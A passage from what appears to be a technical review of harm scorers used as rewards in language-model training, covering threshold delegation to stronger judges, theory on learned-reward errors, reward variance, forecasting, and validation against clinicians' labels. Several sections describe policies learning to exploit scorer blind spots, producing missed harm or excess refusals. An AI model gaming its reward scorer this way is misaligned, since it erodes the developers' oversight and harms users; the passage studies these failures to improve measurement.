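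Raising τ leaves fewer misses unchecked. At 0.99, Jev confidently passed 1.9% of harmful responses, down from 11.2% at the lower setting, but it delegated 63% of all responses to the stronger judge. In a training run with about 30,700 responses to harmful prompts, that would mean around 19,400 calls to the judge, compared with 6,000 at the lower setting.

The extra calls may achieve little, because the stronger judge can miss the same harmful responses as the first. Jev confidently passed 10 responses that human labelers marked as harmful. GPT-4o mini, the judge used for delegation in training, flagged none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one. If this small sample is typical, the second judge would also pass most of the misses that a higher τ sends to it.

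GPT-4o mini did better on the responses Jev was unsure about, catching 7 of 9 harmful ones, but it flagged 58% of the harmless ones, so its *J* there was only about 0.2. The policies trained with delegation reflect this. On Llama, their attack success on HarmBench was not clearly lower than with Jev's probability alone, but refusals of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 26% to 50% in one seed and from 16% to 39% in the other.

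Combining the two judges' rewards can also push training towards answers that Jev classifies with low confidence, wherever GPT-4o mini tends to pass them. In this set-up, a response that Jev confidently passed with a score of 0.02 received a reward of 0.98, but one that Jev classified with low confidence and GPT-4o mini passed received 1. In a group with seven refusals at 0.98 and one low-confidence answer at 1, GRPO gives the low-confidence answer an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. Capping the reward for passes from GPT-4o mini at the lowest reward for a confident pass from Jev, 0.93 here, would remove that advantage.

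## Which measurements predict the trained policy

A developer has to choose a harm scorer, a threshold and a form of reward before training starts. Picking the most accurate candidate on a labelled test set can miss differences that appear only after training. Lee and colleagues used one scorer, Jev, to provide two forms of reward. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell when the reward was Jev's probability and rose when it was Jev's verdict. Jev's errors on the test set were the same in both cases, so they could not have predicted the difference.

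### What a low average error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards over a data distribution *D*, divided by the range of true rewards. They measure a trained policy's *regret* as how far its true reward falls below that of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call *D* safe for an error ε and a regret *L* if fully optimising any reward model with an error of at most ε on *D* produces a policy with regret below *L*.

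If *D* gives every possible output some probability, a small enough ε always makes it safe. However, the ε needed depends on the rarest output. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition reduces to

ε < *L* · min *D*(*y*) / √2

If the rarest output has a probability of one in a million and the developer wants a regret below 0.1, the average error has to be below about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues prove that this bound can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

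With a more realistic ε, *D* is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least *L* and writes only outputs whose total probability under *D* is below ε. Suppose one style of harmful answer makes up less than 1% of a test set. A scorer could pass every answer in that style, judge everything else correctly and still have an average error below 1%. A policy that wrote only in that style would then earn the full reward. The example in the paper's summary is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Adding such answers to the test set doesn't solve the problem if there are many possible styles. With 100 styles that have no outputs in common, at least one must make up 1% or less of any test set.

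A KL penalty changes both results. A small enough error now guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already optimal for the true reward with the penalty. But a data distribution is still unsafe if it gives too little probability to the outputs of a worst-case policy, and the threshold now depends on the strength of the penalty. In the standard set-up for learning from human preferences, where *D* consists of the starting policy's own outputs, *D* is also unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting policy writes very rarely.

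The result with a penalty applies less directly to harm scorers. Its argument uses a reward model that overcomes the penalty by giving rare bad outputs very large rewards, but a harm scorer's reward cannot exceed 1. As in the earlier example with a blind spot, missed harm can then become more likely relative to harmless answers only because false alarms slightly lower the reward for harmless answers. This small difference in reward matters when β is small.

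These are worst-case results, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, however unlikely a developer is to end up with it. They also assume that training reaches the optimum, but errors on very rare outputs hardly affect a short run. For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues derive an exact test of whether a distribution is safe, but the test requires knowing the true reward.

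### Reward variance

Training also has to make progress in a limited time, and its speed depends on how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two properties of a reward model. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of outputs that the model puts in the right order. *Reward variance* is the average squared difference between the reward for an output sampled from the policy and the mean reward for its prompt. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

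To test the theory, they used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five weaker ones on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the starting policy, Pythia-2.8B, and how many came from other models' answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the rewards closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a policy on each with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output with others for the same prompt.

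| Pairs from the starting policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| (Perfect ranking, squeezed) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The next table shows how well each property predicted the increase in reward after one pass through the training prompts. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation and then the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if they are reversed.

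| Property | Increase in the training reward | Increase in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98; 1.00 | 0.83; 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76; 0.14 | −0.28; 0.20 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.93; −0.94 | −0.51; −0.54 |
| Average of variance and both accuracies | 0.68; 0.89 | 0.94; 0.83 |

Accuracy on other models' outputs was misleading here. The rank correlations imply that the most accurate of the five ordinary reward models by this measure (76.2%) raised the true reward least.

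The evidence against accuracy on the policy's own outputs is much weaker, because it depends on one artificial case, the squeezed reward model. With only six reward models, one such case can completely change a correlation. The other five rank exactly the same by this accuracy as by variance, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

High reward variance can't make up for a bad ranking. Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not the largest increase in the true reward. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

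The variance of a harm scorer that returns verdicts is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of outputs it flags. A scorer that flags half of all outputs at random has the highest possible variance and a *J* of 0. For the scorer in the running example, the difference between harmful and harmless outputs accounts for 67% of the variance at a harm rate of 20%, but only 13% at a harm rate of 1%, where most of the variance comes from false alarms. A developer can learn little about a harm scorer from its total variance without knowing how much of it reflects true harm.

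### Errors that help or don't matter

Ranking accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues argue that errors differ in what they do to training, and sort them into three groups:

- *Harmful* errors give a bad output a high reward, or give a middling reward to a bad output that the policy writes often.
- *Benign* errors involve outputs that the policy hardly ever writes, or outputs whose reward stays below the policy's starting average even with the error.
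- *Beneficial* errors give a low reward to a mediocre output that would otherwise hold the policy back.

Suppose a policy's average reward is 0.78 and the scorer gives a clearly harmful answer a harm score of 0.60 when it should be 0.95. Its reward is then 0.40 instead of 0.05. This error is benign because both rewards are below average, so training generally makes the answer less likely in either case.

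A theorem about mediocre outputs shows how reward errors can be beneficial. It assumes one best output, one mediocre output and a set of bad ones, with no features in common. The best output starts out much rarer than the mediocre one, with probability *p*. If training uses the true reward, the time to get close to the best result is at least proportional to *p* to the power −14/13. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre output the lowest score, the time is at most proportional to 1/*p*. The gap between the two times grows without limit as *p* shrinks, but the ratio of the two bounds grows slowly, doubling each time the best output becomes about 8,000 times rarer. The real advantage may be larger than these bounds show.

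In one of their simulations, the best output gets a reward of 1 and starts at a probability of 5%, the mediocre one gets 0.8 and starts at 50%, and the rest get −1. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre output's logit initially rises eight times as fast as the best output's, and the policy settles on the mediocre output for a long time. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre output −1 instead, its logit falls and the policy moves straight towards the best output. The starting variance is 0.82 with the true reward and 0.19 with the faulty one, so choosing the reward with the higher variance would select the one that leads to the best output more slowly.

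The theorem depends on the outputs having nothing in common. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, learning the mediocre one can help. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints on its answers, one much easier than the other. The model learned only the easier constraint when it got half credit for each. When it got credit only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

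### Weighting errors by their effect on training

Shang and colleagues turned the categories into a measure called harm-aware accuracy, where "harm" means harm to training. It does not count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse answer's reward is below the starting policy's average for that prompt, which they estimate from 10 samples. They then trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, on UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The rank correlations below, calculated from their published results, show how well each measure predicted the increase in true reward.

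| Starting policy | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The new measure did better on the two Llama models and made little or no difference on the others. Weighting each pair by how likely the policy was to write the answers did not consistently help. Accuracy correlated negatively with the training results when it was measured on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, instead of on the training prompts.

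Chance partly explains why the measurements predict the trained policy only weakly. On Qwen, nine of the 13 reward models raised the true reward by 2.18 to 2.21. Repeated runs with the same reward model typically differed by about 0.01, so the ranking of those nine is unreliable.

The large failures are more worrying, and they came from one small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, in the middle of the 13 reward models. It produced the largest gain of any of them on OLMo (0.28), but it lowered the true reward by 1.95 on Llama-3.2-1B and by 0.97 on Qwen. No other reward model lowered the true reward of any of the four policies. Its harm-aware accuracy was between 83% and 89% for all four, so that metric did not predict the collapses. A single score for a reward model, computed without reference to the policy, cannot predict both the gain on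 OLMo and the loss on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Accuracy across other studies

The survey by Gupta and Joshi contains several similar cases from work on checkable answers. xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based program Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that works through a checklist is less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies. A model that scores individual reasoning steps resisted deliberate attacks before training, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

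Accuracy still has some predictive value. In one study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those ranges are too coarse for choosing between two good judges, and they don't apply to harm scorers, because accuracy depends on the harm rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a scorer that never flags anything is 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the scorer in the running example.

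A reward model's accuracy sometimes predicts how well the trained policy will perform. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy on held-out robot trajectories and performance after reinforcement learning in simulation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do. Both results suggest that accuracy is more informative when the test closely matches the task.

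Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained with two versions of a judge that reasons in writing, one trained for the task and one not. The trained judge's policy reached the higher peak rating, 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

Error rates can also shift during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that graded medical answers against written criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. They treat this kind of drift as a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a trusted reference.

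### A forecast from the policy's own outputs

The most successful forecasts so far use samples from the policy that is about to be trained. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predict what happens when a developer changes the reward model partway through training. For a feature *f* of the outputs, such as the number of headings, the forecast is

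change in the average of *f* ≈ κ · Cov(*f*, Δ*r*)

Here Δ*r* is the new reward minus the old one, and κ is a constant that depends on how far training goes. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the feature gain more reward than other outputs to the same prompt. Computing it takes only a set of samples and two sets of scores.

Wang and colleagues made eight copies of a reward model, each altered to change how it valued features such as headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from six partly trained policies and fixed their forecasts before running the training. As planned, they excluded two alterations because the responses became extremely long. For the other six, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same direction for every policy, and all 20 were right after 200 steps. With κ fitted for each feature,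 the forecasts explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. With κ fixed in advance, they explained 66% of the changes after three real upgrades of the reward model.

Forecasting true quality was harder. The same method ranked the alterations by their effect on the gap between the training reward and stronger judges' scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over the first 30 steps. By step 200 the ranking had reversed for the artificial alterations but still held for the real upgrades. Wang and colleagues found that the covariance could grow or change sign when they recomputed it at a later checkpoint, so a forecast made at the start may become unreliable as training continues.

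A developer could apply the method to a harm scorer by setting *f* to 1 for outputs that a reference judge considers harmful and using the reward in place of Δ*r*. If errors are random, the covariance on a prompt is −*Jh*(1 − *h*), so a scorer with a positive *J* should reduce harm at first. Computing the covariance separately for each kind of harm would be more useful.

But the forecast may fail for rare kinds of response. In the earlier blind-spot example, the kind that is never caught has a covariance of +0.002, which predicts slow growth, but it became rarer in the simple softmax model. The rarest feature that Wang and colleagues tested appeared in 3% of responses. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a harm scorer.

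### Measuring a harm scorer during training

Most of the evidence in this section comes from mathematics, code and general preference rewards. It supports measuring a scorer on the outputs of the policy it will train, but it doesn't establish a minimum score for a harm scorer. The table adapts the main items of a reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose for answer checkers.

| Recommendation for answer checkers | Equivalent for a harm scorer |
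|---|---|
| Identify the checker, its version and its settings | Also give the question or template, the threshold, the treatment of borderline labels and the form of the reward |
| Report both error rates, or *J*, with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training | Report recall and false-alarm rate at both points, for each kind of output |
| Test the two types of error separately, probe the checker with adversarial inputs, and count invalid responses | Search separately for harmful text that passes and harmless text that the scorer flags, and count outputs that get no usable score |
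| Track a trusted reward beside the training reward | Track a reference judge's harm rate beside the training reward |
| Report the best and final checkpoints, and several random seeds | Do the same for harm and for refusals of harmless prompts |
| Use more than one model family, and break results down by problem and category | Break results down by prompt group and subject as well |

The breakdown by kind of output shows whether the scorer has become worse or the policy has changed what it writes. In the softmax example, average recall fell even though recall on each kind of harm stayed the same. A developer who saw only the average might look for a fault that appeared during training, even though the scorer's blind spot was there from the start.

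Harmless outputs need the same treatment, with separate counts for at least refusals, partial answers and detailed answers. The final measurement should also include outputs sampled at the start, so that it covers useful answers the policy has stopped writing.

A reference judge makes it practical to measure the scorer's recall, but the judge's own errors distort the result more as harm becomes rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful at the end of training and the scorer flags 9 of them. A judge that catches all 10 but also mislabels 2% of the harmless outputs will report about 30 harmful outputs. If the scorer's false alarms are independent of the judge's, the scorer flags about 10 of those 30, so its recall appears to be about a third when it is really 90%. If the judge instead misses the same harmful outputs as the scorer, the measured recall will be too high. Someone has to check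 a sample of the judge's labels by hand, including outputs that neither flagged.

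## How experts validate harm scorers

Developers usually validate a harm scorer by having a few experts label tens to hundreds of outputs and comparing their labels with the scorer's labels for the same outputs. They then report that the scorer agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) carefully tested VERA-MH, an open benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, against clinicians' ratings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, they simulated 90 conversations between three ordinary chatbots and language models playing users. Three clinicians, from a pool of six, rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. They rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant. GPT-4o then applied the same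 rubric as a judge. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With GPT-4o added as another rater, it was 0.76.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *VERA-MH* as grounds for trusting a language model as the benchmark's judge. By then they had expanded the benchmark from 10 simulated users to 100 and were using it to test mostly newer chatbots.

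Other recent studies of mental health conversations used different designs. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated transcripts of chatbots talking to simulated patients. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied Jev) had two experts judge whether an AI counsellor's behaviour was harmful. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) relied on two raters who had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested no scorer and measured only how well psychiatrists agreed with each other. The table also includes OpenAI's clinician reviews and the audit by Lee and colleagues of policies trained on Jev's scores.

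| Study | Outputs labelled | Raters | Where the outputs came from | Share harmful | Agreement between raters | Scorer against raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 conversations, 5 ratings each | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | Three ordinary chatbots with simulated users | 24% of ratings | α 0.77 | α 0.81 with the majority |
| Vowels and colleagues | 151 transcripts | 6 clinicians, at least 3 per transcript | Simulated patients, selected for a balance of risks | – | 89.4% | 94.2% with the consensus |
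| *MHSafeEval* | 100 dialogues | 2 experts | Adversarial search, all severity levels | 90% or 74%, depending on the expert | – | 78–87%; κ 0.33–0.39 |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 responses, 7 questions each | 2 non-clinicians | Four ordinary models, 16 prompts describing psychosis | – | κ 0.80 | κ 0.56–0.75 with the consensus |
| OpenAI | Over 1,800 responses | Psychiatrists and psychologists | GPT-5 and earlier models, difficult conversations | – | 71–77% | – |
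| Jafari and colleagues | 360 responses, 8 scores each | 3 psychiatrists | Four ordinary models, synthetic prompts | – | ICC 0.09–0.30 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 200 responses | 2 annotators | Policies trained against the scorer, half of them disputed or uncertain cases | About 10% | 85%; κ 0.21 | 10 confident misses |

### High agreement with low kappa

The κ in the table is *Cohen's kappa*, which compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

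κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one rater calls a share *a* of outputs harmful and the other a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When both call nearly everything harmful, or nearly everything harmless, they would agree most of the time even if they labelled at random at those rates, so kappa can be low despite high agreement.

*MHSafeEval* used GPT-4o mini as a judge to rate each dialogue's severity from 1 to 5, and counted ratings of 2 or higher as harmful. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, which exclude dialogues where an expert was neutral.

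| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 5 | 14 |
| Only the expert says harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Both say harmless | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The judge agreed with Expert A more often than with Expert B, but its kappa with A is lower because A called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful. A judge that flagged every dialogue would have agreed with A 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

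The judge flagged more than 90% of the dialogues that each expert considered harmful, but it also flagged 5 of the 9 that A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that B did. Its *J* (recall minus false-alarm rate) was therefore only about 0.36 against A and 0.33 against B, although the paper describes the alignment with human judgment as strong. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose reward for more than half of its harmless answers.

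A low kappa doesn't always mean a weak scorer, though. For a scorer with recall *t* and false-alarm rate *f*, compared with correct labels,

κ = 2*h*(1 − *h*)*J* / [*h*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *h*)]

where *h* is the harm rate and *q* the share of outputs that the scorer flags. Kappa has the same sign as *J*, but its size also depends on the harm rate. The scorer in the running example has a *J* of 0.85 in every row below.

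| Harm rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 |

Reese and colleagues use a scale on which a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect" and one between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair". The same scorer would get either rating, depending on the sample. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because it handles imbalanced labels better. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but kappas from samples with different shares of harm still can't be compared.

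This also complicates comparisons between questions in the same study. Reese and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges and found a kappa of 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. They suggest that embellishment is harder to define. Embellishment may also have been rarer, and readers can't distinguish between the two explanations from kappa alone.

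Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, because it can be high when there is little to detect. In *K-Bench*, GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on all 1,270 items about clinical judgement. The models on the benchmark's leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 on those items, so if the validation transcripts were similar, a judge that always gave full marks would have done almost as well. Agreement was lower where the answers varied more, at 87.0% on items about how well the chatbot explored a risk and 77.5% on ratings of how severe a patient's suicide risk was.

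### Which way the errors run

Agreement and kappa stay the same if the scorer and the expert swap labels, so neither statistic distinguishes misses from false alarms. Suppose a scorer and an expert label 200 outputs. They both call 40 harmful and 140 harmless, and only the expert calls the other 20 harmful. Agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.74, and the scorer has missed a third of the harmful outputs. If only the scorer had called those 20 harmful, agreement and kappa would not change, but the scorer would have perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Used as a reward, the first scorer might teach a policy to produce the kinds of harm the scorer misses, while the second might teach it to refuse.

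Bentley and colleagues report that, across 1,350 comparisons between GPT-4o and an individual clinician, GPT-4o underestimated the harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times. The error rates differ more than these counts, because the clinicians gave only about 323 ratings of high potential for harm and more than 1,000 of the other kinds. GPT-4o underestimated the harm in 19% of the comparisons where the clinician rated it high, and overestimated it in about 5% of the rest.

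The real miss rate was even higher. GPT-4o gave 98 ratings of high potential for harm, which makes 294 comparisons with the ratings of three clinicians. It overestimated the harm in 53 of these, so at most 241 matched a clinician's harmful rating, or 75% of the clinicians' 323 harmful ratings. The count of underestimates leaves out at least 20 misses, which must be cases where GPT-4o answered "not relevant". Against the clinicians' majority rating, the four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested had a recall of 77% to 85%.

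The errors also differed by dimension. Overall, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' majority on 6.6% of ratings and more lenient on 6.6%. On whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to, GPT-4o was too lenient on 10.5% of ratings and too harsh on 6.6%. On whether the chatbot guided the user to human care, it was too harsh on 13.3% and too lenient on 5.3%. A policy trained on GPT-4o's ratings could therefore learn to ask fewer direct questions and make more referrals than the clinicians would want.

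### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Some of the scorer's apparent errors will be the experts' own. Suppose two equally good experts give yes-or-no labels, and each errs independently at a rate *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If two experts agree 77% of the time, the top of OpenAI's range, each errs about 13% of the time. A perfect scorer would then show only 87% accuracy against either expert. A majority vote of three experts is more reliable than one expert, so a perfect scorer would show higher accuracy against it.

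| Two experts agree | Each expert's error rate | Perfect scorer against one expert | Perfect scorer against a majority of three | Scorer as good as one expert, against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 18% | 82% | 92% | 77% |
| 77% | 13% | 87% | 95% | 83% |
| 89.4% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 99.1% | 93.6% |

The last column matters for *K-Bench*, whose judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 89.4% of the time. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But a judge only as accurate as one clinician would be expected to agree with the consensus of three other clinicians about 93.6% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's lead could therefore come from comparing the judge with a consensus but the clinicians with one another. This calculation is rough, because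 some items had more than two possible answers and the researchers reviewed ties and discrepancies themselves. The 94.2% also covers all 151 transcripts, apparently including those used to tune the judge's prompt.

Bentley and colleagues report both kinds of comparison. Reliability was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 with GPT-4o as an additional rater, and these two figures can be compared directly. GPT-4o's reliability against the majority of clinicians was 0.81, which shouldn't be compared with the clinicians' 0.77. The raw counts were just as close, with pairs of clinicians disagreeing in 229 of 1,350 comparisons and GPT-4o disagreeing with a clinician in 232.

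Label errors distort recall more than accuracy when harm is uncommon. If 20% of outputs are harmful and the expert errs 13% of the time on harmful and harmless outputs alike, about 37% of the outputs the expert labels harmful are actually harmless. A perfect scorer would label all of those harmless, so its measured recall would be about 63%. Lowering its threshold to raise that figure would only add false alarms.

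A scorer can also exceed the ceiling by sharing the expert's mistakes, which could happen if it learned from the same expert's labels. If experts share mistakes with each other, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the calculated ceiling is too high. Bentley and colleagues warn that their clinicians may have agreed more because they all worked for one company, Spring Health, and had intensive training and feedback during the study.

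### Disagreement that isn't error

The ceiling calculation assumes that each output has a correct label and that experts sometimes miss it. Jafari and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for mental health. In their study, three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

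The psychiatrists disagreed most about how well a response acknowledged the limits of AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, while Expert A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, Expert C explained that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

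Neither expert had made a mistake, so averaging in more experts' scores would not bring the result closer to a correct answer. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such an average represents no psychiatrist's actual judgment, and they recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

Their interviews are good evidence that some of the disagreement was principled, but the low ICCs probably exaggerate how much the experts disagreed. ICC falls when scores bunch together, much as kappa falls when one label dominates, and Expert C's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, which left little room for variation. The experts disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and least about those on ADHD, but the gap was modest. Scores were on average about 0.60 points from the mean for the first two and 0.46 for ADHD.

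How researchers ask the question also affects how well experts agree. Bentley and colleagues broke their rubric into 30 specific items, and their clinicians agreed much better. The most common disagreement was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, because a single item could change the rating from one to the other. Clearer wording should reduce such disagreements.

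A precise rubric can also hide disagreement about principles. Experts A and C would probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI but disagree about whether it should. High agreement on the first question is good evidence that a scorer can apply the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

A reward could preserve the disagreement by using the share of experts who object as the harm score. If one expert in three considers a response harmful, a majority vote gives it the full reward, while averaging the labels gives it about 0.67. Averaging would therefore teach the policy to avoid disputed responses when it has an undisputed alternative. That seems sensible for advice about suicide, but it may favour bland answers. Expert B, the third psychiatrist in the study, considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat.

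Averaging the experts' numerical scores can also give them very unequal influence under GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each prompt. Expert C gives nearly every response a 2, which adds the same amount to each reward, so the subtraction removes it. In most groups of responses, C would have no effect on training, and the experts with more varied scores would shape the policy. A developer who wants C's standard to count would do better to make it a separate requirement.

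Before choosing between these approaches, it would help to know how much of the disagreement comes from experts applying different standards and how much from carelessness. Having each expert relabel some outputs without seeing the first label would give an indication, because an expert who applies a different standard should give the same answer again, whereas careless errors should often change.

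### Labelling outputs from a trained policy

Only Lee and colleagues are known to have asked people to label outputs from a policy trained against the scorer they were checking. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed responses from a model that OpenAI had trained to handle these conversations better, but OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether an automated grader supplied the reward, or how often its graders agreed with the clinicians. The other studies used existing chatbots.

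In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's reliability as a judge varied even among existing chatbots. Its agreement with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. Some of this gap reflects how hard the conversations were to judge, because the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's. Bentley and colleagues designed the benchmark so that developers can see which item caused a poor rating and improve their models accordingly. A developer who does so is optimising against the judge, and the original validation may no longer describe how well the judge rates the improved model.

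*MHSafeEval* did optimise against its judge, but it searched for replies the judge would flag, whereas training favours replies the judge would pass. It used the judge's feedback to rewrite the simulated client's messages until the judge flagged the counsellor's reply or the search reached its limit of five revisions. Such a search tends to collect false alarms, just as training can collect misses, which may be one reason the judge flagged so many dialogues that the experts considered harmless. When a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rescored the counsellors' replies, it agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on which chatbot played the counsellor.

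Lee and colleagues drew their 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two training runs. A simple random sample would have contained few misses, so they concentrated on cases where misses were more likely:

- 98 responses that both Jev and the reference judge Qwen3Guard considered safe;
- 60 that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial;
- 40 on which Jev was uncertain;
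- 2 that Jev confidently flagged.

Two annotators independently labelled each response, following a published set of hazard guidelines. One of them could not judge seven responses. Of the other 193, they agreed on 164, or 85%. Kappa was only 0.21, because both called most responses harmless and would have agreed on about 81% by chance. Based on these figures, they agreed that a response was harmful only about six times.

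The kappa was low partly because half the sample consisted of disputed or uncertain cases. Qwen3Guard and the other reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed better with each other (kappa between 0.56 and 0.62), but they were labelling ordinary training outputs.

When the two annotators disagreed, the final label followed the designated annotator. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful, eight of them from the group of 60. None of the ten was labelled harmful by both annotators. Another 12 responses in the group of 60 were labelled harmful only by the other annotator. If that annotator had decided the disagreements, this group would have had at least 12 confident misses instead of eight, and those 12 would not have included any of the eight.

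This weakens the earlier evidence that stronger judges share Jev's misses, because that evidence comes from the same ten responses. The judges may have missed real harm, or they may have read borderline answers in a reasonable way. More annotators could show how widely people object to these ten responses, though they might not agree either.

The two audited runs also used relatively gentle training, with a KL penalty ten times as strong as in the main experiments and half the learning rate. Their policies stayed much closer to the starting model, ending with a median KL divergence of 0.06 per token, compared with 0.27 to 0.40 in runs with the weaker penalty. The audit did not include the more worrying runs, which were trained on Jev's verdicts or on WildGuard's scores.

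## What small expert samples can establish

Suppose an expert labels 100 outputs and finds 10 harmful ones, and the scorer flagged nine of those 10. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The 90 harmless outputs don't narrow that range, because recall depends only on harmful outputs. They do help estimate the false-alarm rate, which is probably between 1% and 11% if the scorer flagged four of them.

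The table shows how the range for recall narrows as the expert finds more harmful outputs, assuming the scorer catches 90% of them each time. The last two columns give the number of randomly chosen outputs the expert would have to label.

| Harmful outputs | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Labels needed, harm rate 20% | Labels needed, harm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% to 99.7% | 50 | 1,000 |
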